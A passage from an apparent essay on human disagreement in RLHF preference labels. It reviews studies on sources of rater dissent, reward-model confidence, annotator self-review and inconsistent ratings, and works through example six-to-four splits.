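Developers therefore need to find out whether dissent comes from error or conviction before they choose a method. One way is to read the contested items and look for the cause. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues sorted small samples from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 by ten sources of disagreement, grouped into four classes. A pair of responses could have several sources, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

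| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Different valid readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Answering versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
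| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken responses | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than rater mistakes. The table supports this only in part, because the researchers inferred the causes from the text of the responses, which can't show whether a rater clicked the wrong one. If a tired rater does this when two responses differ in length, the mistake looks like a disagreement about length. The "errors" in the table are also mainly faults in the responses, which raters may miss or weigh differently.

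The second half of the study examines what reward models learn from such pairs. The models were about as confident when raters had diverged as when they had agreed. A Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average 79% chance of winning when no rater had rejected the majority's choice, and 80% when raters had diverged. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 75% and 72%.

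In theory, training on every rater's judgement should teach the model the vote shares. On MultiPref, it only made the model less confident on all pairs, with confidence of 67% on agreed pairs and 66% on split ones. Keeping disagreement in the data therefore does not guarantee that a model learns which pairs raters disagree on. When Zhang and colleagues used every judgement and also had the model predict a distribution of scores for each response, detection of split pairs improved by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

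AI judges had a similar fault. They consistently picked a winner when people disagreed, which could penalise a chatbot for asking the user to clarify an ambiguous prompt.

### Asking raters to check their own labels

A more direct test of error is to show people their own judgements again. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The annotators could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they judged all 1,933 reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them.

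When annotators reviewed the reasons they had given for their labels, they accepted 88.6% of them, but in 37.6% of the items at least one annotator rejected one of their own. Removing the rejected labels raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average number of different labels per item fell only from 1.76 to 1.50. Even careful annotators made many mistakes, but most of the variation remained after they had reviewed their own work.

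The amount of error is harder to measure. The annotators saw everyone's reasons during the review, so some of them may have been persuaded by a colleague instead of noticing a mistake. One item said that newspaper preprints cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents", then that they can cost as much as $5. An annotator called this a contradiction and later withdrew the reason, although two of the other three annotators accepted it. The study counts the label as an error because the annotator withdrew it, but it might equally be a reasonable reading that the annotator stopped believing.

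Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these data in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* to see whether the annotators were aiming at one shared truth or at several individual ones. They estimated how much of the variation in the acceptance of reasons came from each source. If there is one truth, most of the variation should come from hard items. If there are several, more of it should come from the people who wrote the reasons and from pairs of people who understand each other unusually well or badly.

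The variance was 1.16 for the person judging, 0.94 for the item, 0.23 for the pair of judge and writer, and 0.02 for the writer. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better. By their own criterion the result looks mixed, since the variance for items was about four times that for pairs. The largest source of variance was how strict or lenient the judges were, which could come from their outlook or from how careful they were. The 16 pairs include each annotator judging their own reasons, so some of the pair effect may come from people's readiness to accept their own work. Chew and colleagues caution that stable patterns don't prove that a disagreement is legitimate, because two people can share a bad habit.

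### Ratings made up on the spot

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic doubt, that raters may hold no real opinions for a summary to preserve. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that the same person may answer quite differently a few months later. People also form preferences as they answer, from whatever the question brings to mind, and raters may do the same.

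Their most vivid examples come from PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot responses. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a reply that declined to say whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers class the first set of ratings as reflecting no preference. The second looks like a real but unsettled judgement, because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive.

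It is less clear how common this is. In PRISM, the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the two items in 136 pairs of similar items, 20% of the pairs compared. But the two responses were identical in only 65 of the 136 pairs, and people may have good reasons to score different responses differently. A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. When two prompts made the same request in different words, 71% of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

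The paper's main result is that removing the most inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, but its appendix supports a smaller figure. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters from PluriHarms. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts (about 11% of the 150), and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. The 18.6% appears to add the two sets of flips together. The reported 13-point shift in the mean is likewise the gap between the two halves, so removing one half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

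The researchers also measured inconsistency in an unusual way, by comparing how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied in random sets of that person's ratings. "Inconsistent" here does not mean that someone gave the same prompt two different scores. A rater who gives 5 to a question about warning signs and 95 to a request for methods will tend to look less consistent than one who gives 95 to both. The less consistent raters were also more lenient on average, as we would expect if some of them were judging each prompt on its details. Filtering them out could therefore remove a point of view as well as noise.

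The better remedy Ghafouri and colleagues suggest is to show each rater 5% to 8% of their items again, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. This check compares raters' answers with their own earlier ones rather than with the majority's, so a rater who consistently disagrees with the majority passes. It still misses raters who consistently misread the question, and it may fail those who are sincerely torn between answers.

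### Is variation valuable in itself?

Xu and colleagues call preserving variation among raters a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself, and not merely a way to make models more accurate. They would keep the variation even when it doesn't improve accuracy, because chatbots now influence people's decisions and political beliefs, and the training data should reflect the range of values those people hold.

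They accept that some unusual labels are errors, which better training, clearer guidelines and better interfaces should reduce. They also accept that some situations need a single decision, and point to courts, which issue one binding ruling by majority vote but publish the dissenting opinions.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, put more weight on reducing noise. They recommend practice rounds, short tasks and a small pilot study, after which researchers check whether clearer instructions would settle each disagreement. They expect one right answer for things anyone can observe, such as how often a name appears in a document. They expect some reasonable disagreement even in well-defined tasks, such as saying what an unclear image shows, and more when people have to draw on their own beliefs, as in identifying sexist language.

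They also warn against pushing agreement too far. In one study of television violence, researchers defined their categories so tightly that *America's Funniest Home Videos* fell into the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The raters agreed on a classification that few viewers would have accepted. In Coyne's terms, the detailed rules had made the raters an extension of the researchers, when they were supposed to represent the public.

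Both positions want fewer accidental errors and would keep disagreement about values. They differ mainly in what to do with a dissenting label that nobody has checked. Such a label could be a sincere judgement, which would be lost if it were discarded, or a wrong click, which would end up in the training data if it were kept. In self-review, annotators stood by nearly nine in ten of their reasons, which favours keeping these labels by default when the raters are careful and the question is open to interpretation. The case for keeping them is weaker for hurried ratings on a 100-point scale, or for content with little to judge, such as a greeting.

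### Three splits of six to four

Suppose a chatbot states the maximum daily dose of a painkiller, and six raters accept the figure while four reject it. The dose is a matter of fact, so developers should resolve the disagreement. If the four are pharmacists who are right 90% of the time and the six are laypeople who are right 60% of the time, Dawid and Skene's formula gives odds of 9⁴ ÷ 1.5⁶, or about 576 to 1, that the figure is wrong. This assumes that the raters' errors are independent and that the figure was initially as likely to be right as wrong. The developers should label the answer incorrect, or look up the dose.

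Suppose the chatbot answers the earlier question of when Malaysia became independent with "1957". Six raters accept this, and four reject it because they have 1963 in mind. Neither "correct" nor "60% correct" is a good summary. The developers should ask the raters which event they had in mind and keep a separate verdict for each reading. They should also let raters accept both readings, because a forced choice hides rating indeterminacy. A reply that gives both dates might satisfy all ten raters.

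Finally, suppose a user asks whether assisted dying should be legal, and the chatbot argues for one side. Six raters find this acceptable and four object. All ten understood the question, and none has changed their verdict a month later. The developers should keep the full split and recruit a larger, representative sample to measure it. If they need one policy for every user, they can put it to a vote, as long as they choose the voting rule and commit to the outcome before they know which side has won. They should publish the losing side's objections with the decision.
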